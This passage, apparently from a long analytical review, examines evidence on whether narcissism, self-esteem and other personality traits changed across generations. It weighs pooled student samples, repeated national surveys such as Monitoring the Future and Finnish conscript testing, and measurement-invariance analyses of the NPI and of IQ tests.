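| Count all four samples equally | 25% | 17.5 |
| Random-effects weights | 27% | 17.4 |

The question was whether American students in general had changed, and Davis is only one college, no matter how many of its students take the test.

Twenge and colleagues report that Davis supplied two thirds of the combined data for the 2000s. When Twenge and Foster added campus to the regression as a predictor, the rise in scores reappeared. With that adjustment, the year slope depends on whether later Davis students outscored earlier ones and on the trend among the remaining samples, not on the gap between Davis and the other colleges.

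The adjustment is right, but it leaves Twenge's original trend dependent on small samples. In the example, the 2004 average without Davis comes from 480 people at three colleges. If colleges vary by 1.5 points, that average has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, almost as large as the disputed rise. The full trend is more reliable because it uses many years, but only if the mix of colleges didn't change over time.

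### How much two points matter

Trzesniewski and Donnellan also questioned whether the rise would mean much if it were real. A two-point rise is a change in two answers out of 40, and they wrote in The Jury Expert that nobody knows when such a change becomes a problem.

Twenge and Campbell answered that a small shift in the average produces two or three times as many people at the extremes. This is true only far from the average. If scores follow a bell curve and the average rises by 0.33 SD, the share of people above a cutoff doubles if about 3 percent were above it originally, and triples only if about 1 in 1,500 were. The increase at the extremes follows from the shift in the average, so it isn't additional evidence of a change.

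Twenge and Campbell pointed out that the effect of secondhand smoke on lung cancer is less than a quarter as large as the rise in narcissism scores, yet it has led to restrictive laws. But people care about secondhand smoke because they know what lung cancer does, and two more narcissistic answers on a questionnaire have no comparably clear consequence.

The meaning of a rise in NPI scores also depends on which answers changed, because the inventory measures confidence and leadership as well as entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Trzesniewski and Donnellan noted that only 44 of Twenge's 85 samples reported results by gender, and that in those the rise was statistically detectable only among women. They suggested that women at college might simply have become more assertive.

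A rise among women alone would have narrowed the gap between men and women. Men score about 0.26 SD higher, and a meta-analysis that Wetzel and colleagues cite found that this gap was stable from 1990 to 2013. That makes a rise among women alone less likely, at least after 1990. Failing to detect a rise among men in half of the samples is also only weak evidence that men didn't change.

Their broadest objection was to the samples. Students at four-year colleges made up about a fifth of Americans aged 18 to 24, and those in psychology studies were volunteers, so it was unclear which population the averages described. Twenge replied that very little data from random national samples existed. Trzesniewski and Donnellan preferred Monitoring the Future, the survey of high school seniors, but it didn't measure narcissism directly. They applied the same objection to their own California samples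 and advised readers to interpret those cautiously.

### Age or generation

Older adults score lower on narcissism than younger ones, and both sides used this fact as evidence. Twenge and Campbell cited a 2005 survey of almost 35,000 Americans about narcissistic personality disorder, the clinical form of the trait. Interviewers asked whether people had ever had the symptoms. Nine percent of people in their twenties met the criteria, compared with 3 percent of people over 60. Since the older group had lived decades longer in which to develop the disorder, Twenge and Campbell concluded that narcissism had risen strongly from one generation to the next.

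The numbers fit that reading surprisingly well. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is fixed, the average must rise by 0.54 SD for the share above the cutoff to go from 3 to 9 percent. The two groups were born roughly 40 years apart, so the average would have risen by about 0.0135 SD per year. Students' NPI scores rose by 0.33 SD over 24 years, or 0.0138 SD per year.

But the same gap would appear if people became less narcissistic as they matured. The question about lifetime symptoms avoids this problem only if people in their sixties can recognize and report how they behaved at 25. If both generations had been equally narcissistic when young, the older group would have to fail to report about two thirds of its cases. That is a lot to forget, but people may also judge their younger selves more kindly than an interviewer would.

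Roberts, Edmonds and Grijalva argued instead that age differences in narcissism are large compared with any change between generations, and that young people in every generation are more narcissistic than their elders.

This argument holds only if the flat trend Roberts and colleagues found among students isn't the result of a generational rise offset by an opposite period effect. The two would have had to cancel almost exactly, so maturation is the more plausible reason that older people score lower, provided the student trend really is flat.

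### A rise until 2008, then a fall

In their 2021 paper, Twenge and colleagues extended the pooled data to 2013 and analyzed Davis and South Alabama separately. This addressed the campus objection, since neither large campus could affect the pooled trend. Among the 35,095 students in the 164 remaining samples, scores rose by 0.24 SD between 1982 and 2008, then fell by 0.16 SD between 2009 and 2013.

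Twenge and colleagues conclude that narcissism returned to its level in the 1980s and 1990s. A fall of 0.16 SD reverses only two thirds of the rise, so a complete return would require a further drop between 2008 and 2009. They also report that 19 percent of students chose the narcissistic statement for most items in 1982, 30 percent in 2009 and about 19 percent in 2013. On a bell curve, a change from 30 to 19 percent is a fall of 0.35 SD, about twice the fall in their regression, so the size of the decline after 2008 is less clear than its direction.

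At Davis, 58,287 students took the NPI between 2002 and 2015. Their average score rose until 2008 and then fell. The correlation between year and yearly average was 0.92 before the turning point and −0.93 after it. These are ecological correlations, which leave out the differences among students within each year, and all of the yearly averages were between 13 and 16 points.

South Alabama has yearly data from 2006 to 2016, plus one sample from 1994 of only 119 students, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The rise before 2008 is based on that sample and three later years, and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The fall after 2008 was much clearer.

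The two campuses therefore give better evidence for the fall than for a long rise. Davis shows a rise over only six years, and neither campus has data from the 1980s. The main advantage of the campus data is that a changing mix of colleges can't explain the results, though a change in which students signed up for studies still could.

### Was it the recession?

Twenge and colleagues suggested that the recession of 2007 to 2009 reversed the trend. When jobs are scarce, young people may become more modest about their prospects and depend more on others.

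If this is right, narcissism should be lower in years with high unemployment and higher in years when more young people have jobs. As a test, the table gives the standardized slopes in the three data sets after adjusting for year.

| Data | Unemployment rate | Share of people aged 20 to 24 with jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled samples, 1982–2013 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| Davis, 2002–2015 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| South Alabama, 1994–2016 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

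Only the pooled samples support the explanation. On the two campuses, the links were close to zero and statistically insignificant. If the Davis analysis stops in 2013, both links point in the predicted direction, but they still aren't significant. Without the adjustment for year, Davis students' scores were higher when more young people had jobs, but scores and youth employment were both falling for much of the period.

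The case for the recession therefore rests mostly on the timing of one turning point, and other events happened at about the same time. Twenge and colleagues mention Barack Obama's election and the spread of social media, where people may come to think less of themselves by comparing themselves with others. They thought something other than the economy was probably lowering scores after 2013. If the recession explanation were right, narcissism should have risen again as unemployment fell in the 2010s, but scores at South Alabama only leveled off.

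### Forty years of samples from 55 countries

*A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic* is by far the largest analysis, covering 1,621 samples with 546,225 people from 55 countries. To match Twenge's studies, Oberleiter and colleagues first examined 371 samples of American students who had taken the standard 40-item version.

Scores in those samples fell by 0.053 points per year, or about 2.2 points (a third of an SD) over the 41 years from 1982 to 2023. This decline is about as large as the rise that started the talk of an epidemic, although it took longer, so calling that rise trivial implies that the decline is trivial too. The size of the decline is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.5 SD, and the year explained only about 2 percent of the variance between samples.

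Oberleiter and colleagues found no clear rise in narcissism scores before 2008. The slope was between −0.012 and 0.042 points per year, depending on which American samples and versions of the questionnaire they included. At the upper figure, scores would rise by 1.1 points over 26 years, compared with about 1.6 points in Twenge's 2021 analysis.

The mix of campuses may explain part of this difference. Oberleiter and colleagues accepted samples from any American college, gave larger samples more weight and didn't adjust for campus. A large, low-scoring campus that entered the data in the 2000s would flatten the trend before 2008, as it did in 2010.

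They also used a computer to search for years in which the trend changed. For the American students, the best fit was a flat line from 1982 to 2017, then a fall of 0.91 points per year until 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the recession explanation, because American unemployment was low from 2017 until the pandemic. But a fall of 4.6 points in five years would be twice the size of the original rise. Such a sudden change is a reason to check whether different students were taking part, or taking the test in a different way.

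A separate line fitted to the years after 2008 also slopes downward, by at least 0.18 points per year in every version of the analysis. This is consistent with the later turning point, because a single line fitted to a flat stretch followed by a steep drop slopes gently downward across both. Scores fell after 2008, but the data don't show which year the decline began.

The worldwide decline was steeper, partly because the mix of countries changed. North America supplied 80 percent of the samples up to 2008 and 45 percent of those after. European students score 1 to 2 points lower than American students, and people in Asian samples score about 2.6 points lower. By a rough calculation, the change in regions alone would lower the worldwide average by half a point. A shift from student to community samples probably lowered it further. Still, scores also fell within North America and Europe, so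 the mix of regions can't explain the whole decline.

The results for gender are inconclusive. Among American students, the trend depended on the share of women in the sample, but the other analyses found no significant difference. Oberleiter and colleagues interpret the American result in two conflicting ways. They first describe smaller changes in samples with more women, but later write that women's scores fell while men's stayed stable.

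Some components of narcissism moved in the opposite direction from the total score. Entitlement rose by 0.020 points per year and exploitativeness by 0.017, while superiority fell by 0.018. These yearly changes are small, but the rise in entitlement would add up to about 0.8 points over 41 years on a six-item subscale. The evidence is limited because no more than 75 samples reported subscale scores, and these were unevenly spread over the years. At South Alabama, entitlement and exploitativeness showed no significant change between 2006 and 2016, while superiority, authority and self-sufficiency fell after the recession. A falling total score therefore doesn't show that students became less entitled.

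### What both sides can accept

Twenge's data and the critics' data now both show that American students' NPI scores fell after about 2008. By the mid-2010s, scores were no longer clearly higher than in the 1980s. Both sides can also accept that scores at Davis rose for several years before 2008, since the critics collected those data themselves.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about the two decades before 2002. Twenge and Campbell counted 58 samples from that period, while the California comparison had two, and this difference favors Twenge and Campbell's estimate of a modest rise. But their 58 samples came from whichever colleges happened to run studies, and none of the long campus series goes back that far. Oberleiter and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could look up the college behind each American sample, add it to the regression and see whether the slope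 before 2008 becomes steeper.

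## Repeated surveys of the same population

If researchers drew every year's sample from the same population by the same rule, differences between campuses couldn't distort a trend. A few large data sets come close to this, but their trends differ. American high school seniors reported about the same self-esteem in 2006 as in 1976, while Finnish conscripts born in 1976 scored 0.65 SD higher on self-confidence than those born in 1962.

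### What the design fixes

Monitoring the Future is a yearly survey of American high school seniors. Researchers select a sample of schools and students meant to represent seniors in the 48 contiguous states, and University of Michigan staff give out the questionnaires in classrooms. In The Jury Expert, Trzesniewski and Donnellan reported that more than 95 percent of the schools approached and over 80 percent of their students took part. Most of the missing students were absent from school, and only 1 percent refused.

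In these surveys, no single college can join late and lower the average. Analysts know when each student answered, and they have individual scores as well as averages. Selective publication isn't a problem either, because the raw data are available for every year.

The design is still a time-lag comparison, so it can't separate period effects from cohort effects. The population can also change, because seniors are only the teenagers who stayed in school. If the share who reach senior year rose from 80 to 85 percent and the additional students scored half an SD below the rest, they would make up about 6 percent of the later seniors. They would lower the average by only 0.03 SD, about a tenth of the NPI gap between students at Davis and Illinois.

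### Thirty years of American seniors

Trzesniewski and Donnellan (2010) analyzed data from more than 450,000 high school seniors surveyed between 1976 and 2006. They correlated each of 31 traits, attitudes and behaviors with the survey year and treated any correlation below 0.10 as no meaningful change. Twenty-two correlations fell below that cutoff, including those for self-esteem, egotism, individualism, loneliness and locus of control. The other nine were between 0.10 and 0.30.

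These correlations are for individuals, so they look much smaller than both the ecological correlations in pooled studies and the changes they describe. If the same number of students took part every year from 1976 to 2006, the SD of the survey year is 8.94 years. A correlation of r then implies a change of 30 × r / 8.94, or about 3.35r, SDs over the whole period.

| Measure | Correlation with year | Change over 30 years, in SDs |
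|---|---|---|
| Expecting to graduate from college | 0.23 | +0.77 |
| Worry about social issues | −0.23 | −0.77 |
| Tolerance of marketing for unnecessary goods | 0.17 | +0.57 |
| Trust in other people | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| *Cutoff for a meaningful change* | *±0.10* | *±0.34* |
| Happiness | 0.02 | +0.07 |
| Self-esteem | −0.02 | −0.07 |

The cutoff therefore makes it quite easy to conclude that nothing changed. The rise in narcissism that started the dispute, 0.33 SD over 24 years, corresponds to a correlation just under 0.10, so it wouldn't count as a change by this standard. Self-esteem and happiness were flat by any reasonable standard, but traits such as locus of control could have shifted moderately and still shown a correlation below 0.10.

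### The argument over items

Twenge and Campbell replied in *Birth Cohort Differences in the Monitoring the Future Dataset and Elsewhere* (2010) that the survey's results mostly matched their own, with trust and civic interest falling and materialism, self-satisfaction and high expectations rising. They attributed the few discrepancies to problems with measurement and scale labels, and objected that Trzesniewski and Donnellan had analyzed only 15 percent of the survey's variables.

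The measurement complaint has some basis. As Jokela, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits*, the survey mostly asks about attitudes and values, so researchers have to build personality scales from a handful of questions. Short scales contain more random error, which widens the spread of scores and shrinks d. If half the variance in a scale were random error, a true rise of 0.39 SD would show up as about 0.28. But random error can't turn a rise of that size into a change of −0.07 in a sample this large.

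The choice of items can affect whether a survey shows a change in self-esteem. In *Increases in Positive Self-Views Among High School Students* (2008), Twenge and Campbell examined 13 questions from the Monitoring the Future survey. Students in 2006 were more satisfied with themselves and scored higher on items about liking themselves than students in the 1970s, but scored lower on two items about feeling competent. A scale that averages liking and competence can therefore stay flat while both change.

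Some of the other items are harder to interpret as personality. Students in 2006 were about twice as likely as earlier students to report an A average, though fewer of them did many hours of homework. If teachers had started grading more generously, those students were reporting their grades accurately. Expecting to finish college is also hard to interpret as personality, because more young Americans were going to college.

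Thirteen questions are also a small selection, and significance tests do little to constrain which ones are chosen, because with 15,000 students at each end of the period, a difference of just over 0.02 SD would be statistically significant. Trzesniewski and Donnellan were right to insist on effect sizes in their reply, *Groundhog Day versus Alice in Wonderland, Red Herrings versus Swedish Fishes*. However, comparing their correlations directly with Twenge's d values understates the changes in the survey by a factor of more than three.

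### Evidence from adults and from other cultures

Pooled studies had implied that social change explained 20 percent of the variation in neuroticism (the tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions) and extraversion among young people. Antonio Terracciano's *Secular Trends and Personality* (2010) found little support for such strong trends in the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging, which tests the same adults repeatedly. Trust had declined, as it had among the seniors, and some other narrow traits had changed slightly. Around the world, social and cultural differences explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the main personality traits.

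A few decades in one country seem to make four times as much difference as living in a different country. This surprising gap would be smaller if people were spread evenly over the years, because the 20 percent, like Twenge's figure for anxiety, would shrink to about 8 percent. Questionnaires may also miss differences between cultures if people judge themselves against their neighbors. The review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* warns that a culture's standards for judging a trait can change separately from the trait. That would affect comparisons between decades too.

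Following the same people prevents changes in who is sampled, apart from dropout, but those people get older. An earlier Baltimore analysis, *Hierarchical linear modeling analyses of the NEO-PI-R scales* (2005), used 5,027 assessments of 1,944 people and found that neuroticism declined up to age 80. An analyst has to separate that decline from any historical change, which raises the identification problem again.

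Longitudinal studies also disagree. Naemi Brandt and colleagues used data from the Seattle Longitudinal Study, collected every seven years from 1956 to 2012 (Association for Psychological Science, *Personality and Birth Cohort*). They concluded that people born at different times differ on average in all five major personality traits, but found little evidence that personality changes at different rates in different cohorts (PsyPost, *New research identifies generational differences in personality*).

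### Finnish conscripts

Since 1982, the Finnish army has given conscripts a personality test in their second week of service, usually at age 19 or 20. Jokela and colleagues analyzed the scores of 419,523 men, 79 percent of all Finnish men born between 1962 and 1976. The test's 218 yes-or-no statements stayed the same throughout.

| Trait | Change from men born in 1962 to men born in 1976, in SDs |
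|---|---|
| Self-confidence | +0.65 |
| Sociability | +0.58 |
| Leadership motivation | +0.55 |
| Activity and energy | +0.47 |
| Achievement striving | +0.38 |
| Dutifulness | +0.27 |
| Deliberation | +0.26 |
| Masculinity (of interests) | +0.03 |

Self-confidence rose by almost 0.05 SD per year, more than three times as fast as narcissism scores among American students.

The group of men tested changed somewhat between cohorts. The data include 66 percent of men born in 1962 but 80 percent of those born in 1976, mainly because the database began in 1982 and missed men who had volunteered early. To test a worst case, Jokela and colleagues assumed that the extra 14 percent were all top scorers and removed them from the 1976 cohort. The rise in a summary score, which weights the traits by the annual earnings they predict, shrank from about €2,500 to €1,400, so changes in who served are unlikely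 to explain all of it.

They also checked whether conscripts had become more eager to make a good impression. The test includes a "lie score", which picks up implausibly virtuous answers. Adjusting for it reduced the rises in dutifulness and deliberation to just under 0.2 SD and cut the other rises by 5 to 10 percent.

About a third of the rise in the summary score came from changes in family background, mostly better-educated parents. Because the surveys sampled the same population each time, this shift is mostly a real change in that population and so part of the trend. In pooled student samples, it might only mean that researchers had recruited at different colleges.

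The scores also predicted earnings at age 30 in every cohort, which suggests that the test kept measuring something useful. This evidence is limited, because if every man in the later cohorts had become slightly more willing to agree with flattering statements, the average score would have risen without changing the ranking of men within each cohort or the link between scores and earnings.

The army's data also suggest that test conditions can affect scores. Between 1995 and 2000, the army gave the test at local draft boards, on average 18 months before service began. The scores of men tested this way, who were born from 1977 to 1979, broke from the earlier trend, although the test's statements had not changed. Jokela and colleagues left these men out of the main analysis. Their results also don't cover women, or men who chose civilian service or had a medical exemption.

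### Applicants for aviation jobs

The German Aerospace Center gave one personality questionnaire to people applying to train as pilots or air traffic controllers. *Do applicants from Generation X, Y, Z differ in personality traits?* (Stelling, 2023) compared 82,147 applicants aged 17 to 24 who took it between 1987 and 2019. All were German citizens applying for the first time, and the questions never changed. The center moved the test from paper to computer in 2000, but scores from the year before and the year after did not differ.

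The published averages suggest that the generations differed more than negligibly, contrary to Stelling's conclusion. The table shows the difference between applicants born in 1965–1980 and those born in 1995–2002, divided by the average SD of the two groups.

| Scale | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity (orderly, principled) | +0.64 | +0.87 |
| Aggressiveness | −0.51 | −0.81 |
| Empathy | +0.39 | +0.32 |
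| Emotional instability | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| Spoiltness (demanding, used to luxury) | −0.37 | −0.49 |
| Extraversion | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to admit faults | −0.39 | −0.62 |

Stelling treated differences between generations as no effect if generation explained less than 1 percent of the variance. This matches Trzesniewski and Donnellan's cutoff, a correlation of 0.10, which also explains 1 percent. About 62 percent of the applicants belonged to the middle generation, so even a steady change of 0.33 SD from the oldest generation to the youngest would explain only 1 percent of the variance.

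Stelling also adjusted for applicants' willingness to admit faults. Self-presentation is a better reason for caution, because later applicants presented themselves more favorably, and people who do that tend to score as more orderly and less aggressive. Among men, willingness to admit faults fell by 0.39 SD, and its correlation with rigidity was about −0.40. By that measure, self-presentation accounts for about 0.16 SD of the 0.64 SD rise in rigidity.

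The remaining 0.48 SD may still not be a change in personality because, as Stelling points out, applicants can now look up which traits the industry wants. A scale of admitted faults won't detect someone who has learned that pilots should be orderly and answers accordingly. Most of the large changes in the table are ones an airline would welcome.

The applicants also changed. Women's share rose from 19 to 28 percent, and the average age fell by two years after Germany ended compulsory service and some schools shortened their courses. Separate figures for men and women account for the change in sex ratio, and Stelling found that age hardly affected the scores. The data do not show whether flying came to attract people with different personalities.

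### Where the two kinds of evidence disagree

The closest pooled estimate for American high school students is from Gentile, Twenge and Campbell (2010), in *Supplemental Material for Birth Cohort Differences in Self-Esteem, 1988–2008*. The table compares this and other pooled results with those from repeated surveys of fixed populations. All changes are in standard deviations (SDs).

| Trait | Pooled studies | Fixed populations |
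|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem or self-confidence | +0.39, American high school students, 1988–2008 | −0.07, American seniors, 1976–2006; +0.65, Finnish men born 1962–1976 |
| Anxiety or emotional instability | About +1, American students, 1952–1993 | −0.35 (men) and −0.30 (women), German applicants, 1987–2019 |
| Extraversion or sociability | About +1, American students, 1966–1993 | +0.58, Finnish men born 1962–1976; +0.10 (men) and −0.09 (women), German applicants, 1987–2019 |

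The pooled figure for extraversion is a conversion of the 20 percent that Terracciano quotes.

The American results for self-esteem conflict most directly because they cover the same country and overlapping ages and years. Both could be right if seniors' self-esteem fell by about 0.4 SD between 1976 and 1988 and then recovered, which can be checked in the survey's yearly data. The mix of items about liking and competence could explain some of the gap, as could the pooled samples, which came from whichever schools researchers used.

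Gentile and colleagues also found that college students' self-esteem rose only in studies that offered four answer options with no neutral midpoint. A real rise shouldn't depend on the answer format. For American teenagers, the survey is the better guide to overall self-esteem, though it may hide opposite changes in different parts of self-esteem.

The results for anxiety are harder to compare because the countries and most of the years differ. The pilot applicants also had a reason to hide worry, since admitting it might end their chance of a career, while students in anonymous studies had no such incentive. Applicants already had this incentive in 1987, so it could produce a trend only if they became better at responding to it, as their declining willingness to admit faults suggests they did.

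Results are most consistent for extraversion. Scores rose among Finnish conscripts, as they did in the pooled American samples, and German applicants' scores rose by 0.3 SD from the first generation to the second before falling back. The Finnish data also suggest that trends do not always vanish in representative samples. The conscripts were nearly a whole population of young men, and their scores rose faster than those in most pooled studies. Still, the review of personality and culture notes that some of Twenge's trends have been hard to replicate in representative samples.

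Neither the Finnish nor the German study could test measurement invariance. Jokela and colleagues had only each man's total score for each trait, and Stelling lacked the pre-2000 answers to individual questions.

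## Item-level analysis: whether a test still measures the same thing

The Finnish army's test had the same 218 statements every year, but conscripts in the 1990s may have understood some of them differently than conscripts in the 1980s did. Researchers can check for such changes if they have people's answers to individual items. A few items on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) worked differently in the 1990s than later, but this barely affected the trend in the total score. The same kind of check on intelligence tests has cast doubt on what several well-known rises and declines in scores mean.

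### A model of one answer

The usual model describes a person's answer to one item as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is something nobody can observe directly, such as a person's level of narcissism. The loading is how much the answer rises with the trait. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose trait level is zero, and analysts usually set zero at the average of the earliest group. The error term covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread word.

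In a large group the errors cancel out, so

average answer = intercept + loading × average trait

Suppose people answer an item on a scale from 1 to 5, and its loading is 0.5 points per standard deviation (SD) of the trait. Over twenty years the average answer rises from 3.0 to 3.2. If the intercept and the loading stayed the same, the average trait rose by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 SD. But if the wording came to sound milder and the intercept rose to 3.2, the average trait didn't change.

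### Four levels of invariance

Wetzel and colleagues distinguish four levels of measurement invariance. Each level adds one condition to those of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What must also stay the same | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go together | An item about leadership starts to go with the items about vanity |
| Metric | The loadings | Enjoying attention becomes a weaker sign of narcissism |
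| Scalar | The intercepts | Equally narcissistic students become readier to call themselves special |
| Strict | The amount of error | Students start to answer more carelessly |

Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means equal loadings and equal intercepts. Equal loadings are like two thermometers with degrees of the same size, and a changed intercept is like one of them always reading two degrees too high. Either thermometer can show how much warmer Tuesday was than Monday. But if someone uses the accurate one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the measured difference will be two degrees too large.

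Comparing averages doesn't require strict invariance, because measurement errors cancel out whatever their size. But more error would still shrink d, as it does on short scales.

### How far a few items can move the average

Suppose students become 15 percentage points more likely to endorse four of the 40 NPI items, although they are as narcissistic as before. The average score then rises by 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 points. If the SD is 6.6 points, that is 0.09 SD, or just over a quarter of the rise that Twenge and colleagues reported in 2008.

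That whole rise of 0.33 SD would require 14 or 15 items to become easier by the same amount, or a shift of 5 or 6 percentage points on every item. If two of the four items had become easier and the other two harder, the average wouldn't have moved.

### Choosing the stable items

*Measuring minds across generations* describes the standard check, which looks for differential item functioning, meaning single items that break the condition of measurement invariance.

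Analysts who find a few such items can still compare the cohorts with a partial invariance model. They let the changed items have different intercepts or loadings in each cohort and hold those of the other items equal across cohorts. The stable items then set the common scale for the comparison.

The weak point of item-level analysis is that the analyst must decide which items are stable. Suppose a test has ten items with equal loadings. Between two cohorts, the average answer stays the same on six items and rises by 15 percentage points on the other four. These averages fit two conclusions equally well. If the six items are stable, the trait didn't change and the other four items became easier. If the four items are stable, the trait rose and the other six became harder.

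Most analysts would choose the first description because it involves fewer changed items. Wetzel and colleagues state that the estimates are unbiased when there are few changed items relative to stable ones. It is reasonable to assume this when words go out of date one at a time, but less so when a social rule changes, because a looser rule about boasting could affect most of the NPI at once.

If every item shifts in proportion to its loading, no analysis of the answers can detect it. Take any number c, add loading × c to each intercept, and subtract c from everyone's trait level:

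(intercept + loading × c) + loading × (trait − c) = intercept + loading × trait

Item-level analysis can find items that moved differently from the rest of the test, but it can't distinguish a more narcissistic generation from one that is equally narcissistic and more willing to admit it. Both explanations predict the same answers for every person and every item. Larger samples can't solve this because it is an identification problem, like the one with age, period and cohort effects.

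### The NPI from the 1990s to the 2010s

Wetzel and colleagues were the first to test whether the NPI worked the same way across cohorts. They compared 1,166 students from the 1990s, 33,647 from the 2000s and 25,412 from the 2010s. The students tested in 1992 had answered only 32 of the 40 items, so the analysis used those 32 for all three cohorts.

Because each NPI item is a choice between two statements, the model predicts the probability of choosing the narcissistic one. The researchers began with a model in which every item worked identically in all three cohorts. They then let the worst-fitting items differ, one at a time, but only if the shift was large enough to matter by the standards of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization. The smallest shift that counted would raise the share of students at a given trait level who chose the narcissistic statement from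 50 percent in one cohort to about 60 percent in another. A rise to about 65 percent would count as "moderate to large", so the invented 15-point shift is close to that threshold.

For the total score, four of the 32 items had different intercepts in the 1990s. Three of the shifts were slight to moderate. The largest was in the choice between "I am no better or no worse than most people" and "I think I am a special person". Students in the 1990s called themselves special more often than equally narcissistic students did later. In the model with separate facets of narcissism, at a trait level where half of later students chose that statement, an estimated 71 percent or so of 1990s students would have. This is the opposite of what one would expect if schools had increasingly taught children to think of themselves as special.

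Yet these items hardly affected the trend. Narcissism fell by 0.25 SD between the 1990s and the 2010s when the model treated all items as stable, and by 0.27 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.33) when it allowed the four to differ. The researchers also calculated that the changed items could distort the total score for equally narcissistic students from different cohorts by 0.05 SD, less than in the invented example.

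This result makes changed items a poor explanation for the fall in this data set, even though undergraduates did come to interpret several items differently, as the paper also stresses. A general change in students' willingness to boast remains a possible explanation.

### Facets and subgroups

The items mattered more for the three facets that Wetzel and colleagues analyzed separately. The table shows all changes from the 1990s to the 2010s in SD units.

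| Score | All items treated as stable | Changed items allowed to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Leadership | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Vanity | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Entitlement | −0.27 | −0.28 |

The correction reduced the estimated decline in leadership by a third and nearly doubled the estimated decline in vanity. At the same level of vanity, students in the 1990s were more likely than later students to call themselves special, but less likely to say that they liked to display their bodies or start new fashions. A few such items affect the score more on a short scale.

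The corrected figure for vanity is doubtful, however. About 41 percent of the students were Asian. Before the correction, vanity rose by 0.18 SD among Asian students and fell by 0.29 SD among the others, which averages to a fall of 0.10 SD and agrees with the table. After the correction, it rose by 0.21 SD among Asian students and fell by 0.08 SD among the others. That averages to a rise of about 0.04 SD, but the corrected figure for all students is a fall of 0.16 SD. The cohorts' ethnic mixes were too similar to explain the discrepancy. The likely reason is that the researchers let different items vary in each analysis, so different sets of stable items fixed the scale.

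The size of the fall in the total score also depends on the model. In a second analysis, Wetzel and colleagues treated each of 16 years as a separate group and had to let 13 intercepts and three loadings differ between years. In this model, scores in 2015 were only 0.15 SD lower than in 1992, and no year before 2014 differed significantly from 1992. The researchers warn against comparing the two analyses directly, because different items were free to vary in each. A cautious estimate of the fall is still between 0.15 and 0.27 SD.

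One subgroup result probably comes from a mistake in the data. The paper reports that scores fell by 0.55 SD among African American students between the 2000s and the 2010s, and that four items changed for them but none for white or Asian students. But its sample description lists 26 percent of students as African American in 2010 and 2 percent in every other year from 2002 to 2015. The Asian share drops from 42 to 24 percent in 2010 and returns to 43 percent in 2011. Someone seems to have recorded many Asian students as African American in 2010. By these percentages, that year's students make up nearly three quarters of the African American group in the 2010s, and Asian students tend to score lower. The error could account for much of the fall and perhaps for the changed items.

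### Berkeley or the 1990s

The 1990s students all came from Berkeley and the later ones from Davis and Illinois, so differences between campuses could explain the changes in both the items and the averages. The four items in the total score that changed all differed between the 1990s and the two later cohorts, and none differed between the 2000s and the 2010s. Students may have begun to understand the items differently before 2002, but it is equally possible that Berkeley students have always understood them differently from students at Davis. The fall of 0.27 SD is also about as large as the 0.29 SD gap between Davis and Illinois, so a similar gap between Berkeley and the later campuses could explain all of it.

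The comparison within Davis doesn't have this problem. Students there scored lower on the total and on all three facets in 2015 than in 2002. To check the 1990s comparison, researchers could give the NPI at Berkeley again and see whether current students answer the "special person" item as their predecessors did or as Davis students do.

### Rising scores on intelligence tests

Item and subtest changes have mattered more in research on intelligence. Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, put the rise at about three IQ points per decade. The IQ scale has an SD of 15, so this is 0.2 SD per decade.

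In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) asked whether these gains were in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. They used five data sets, including Dutch adults tested between 1967 and 1999, Dutch results on an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and Dutch children tested between 1982 and 1993. They fitted the same model to the earlier and later groups and checked whether equal loadings and intercepts fit both. Their analysis used whole subtests instead of single items.

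Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people with the same underlying ability scored differently depending on their cohort, by the same amount at every level of ability. The average gain on those subtests is therefore a misleading measure of how much the underlying ability changed.

A shifted intercept on a subtest can reflect a real change in ability. If people become better at one kind of puzzle and at nothing else, the intercept of that subtest rises because the general factor can't explain the gain. It would be wrong to infer from this gain that they are better at reasoning in general.

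Norway's armed forces have given young men the same test since 1954, which covers figure matrices (pattern-completion puzzles), word similarities and mathematical reasoning. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores until 1993 came mostly from the matrices and the later decline mainly from the word and number tests. They attribute neither trend to a change in general ability.

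With only three subtests, that conclusion depends heavily on which ones are assumed to be stable. An analyst who assumed that the matrices had stayed stable would interpret the rise before 1993 as a rise in general ability, during which the other two subtests became harder. The finding that the subtests moved separately doesn't depend on this assumption, and is enough to show that one total score is a poor summary of what changed.

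### An apparent decline in France

In 2015, Dutton and Lynn reported that intelligence was falling in France and argued that the cause was biological. A recent sample had scored lower on the WAIS-III, a widely used adult intelligence test, than the French sample used to set its norms in 1999.

Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalyzed those data and found that only the subtests that mainly measure cultural knowledge had declined significantly. They found the same pattern in a second study, with constant scores on the other subtests. In the five declining subtests, about a quarter of the items had become significantly harder for people of equal ability.

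Suppose, for example, that a knowledge subtest has 28 questions and an SD of 5 points, and that the share of people answering correctly falls by 15 percentage points on seven of the questions. The average score then falls by 1.05 points, or 0.21 SD. On the IQ scale that is about 3 points, as much as a typical decade of Flynn gains.

Knowledge questions also tend to drift in the same direction. Test writers choose facts that people know when they write the test, and some of those facts later drop out of schoolbooks and conversation. People learn new facts instead, but an old test doesn't cover them. There is no comparable reason for the NPI's items to drift one way, which may be why the items that changed had so little effect on the total score.

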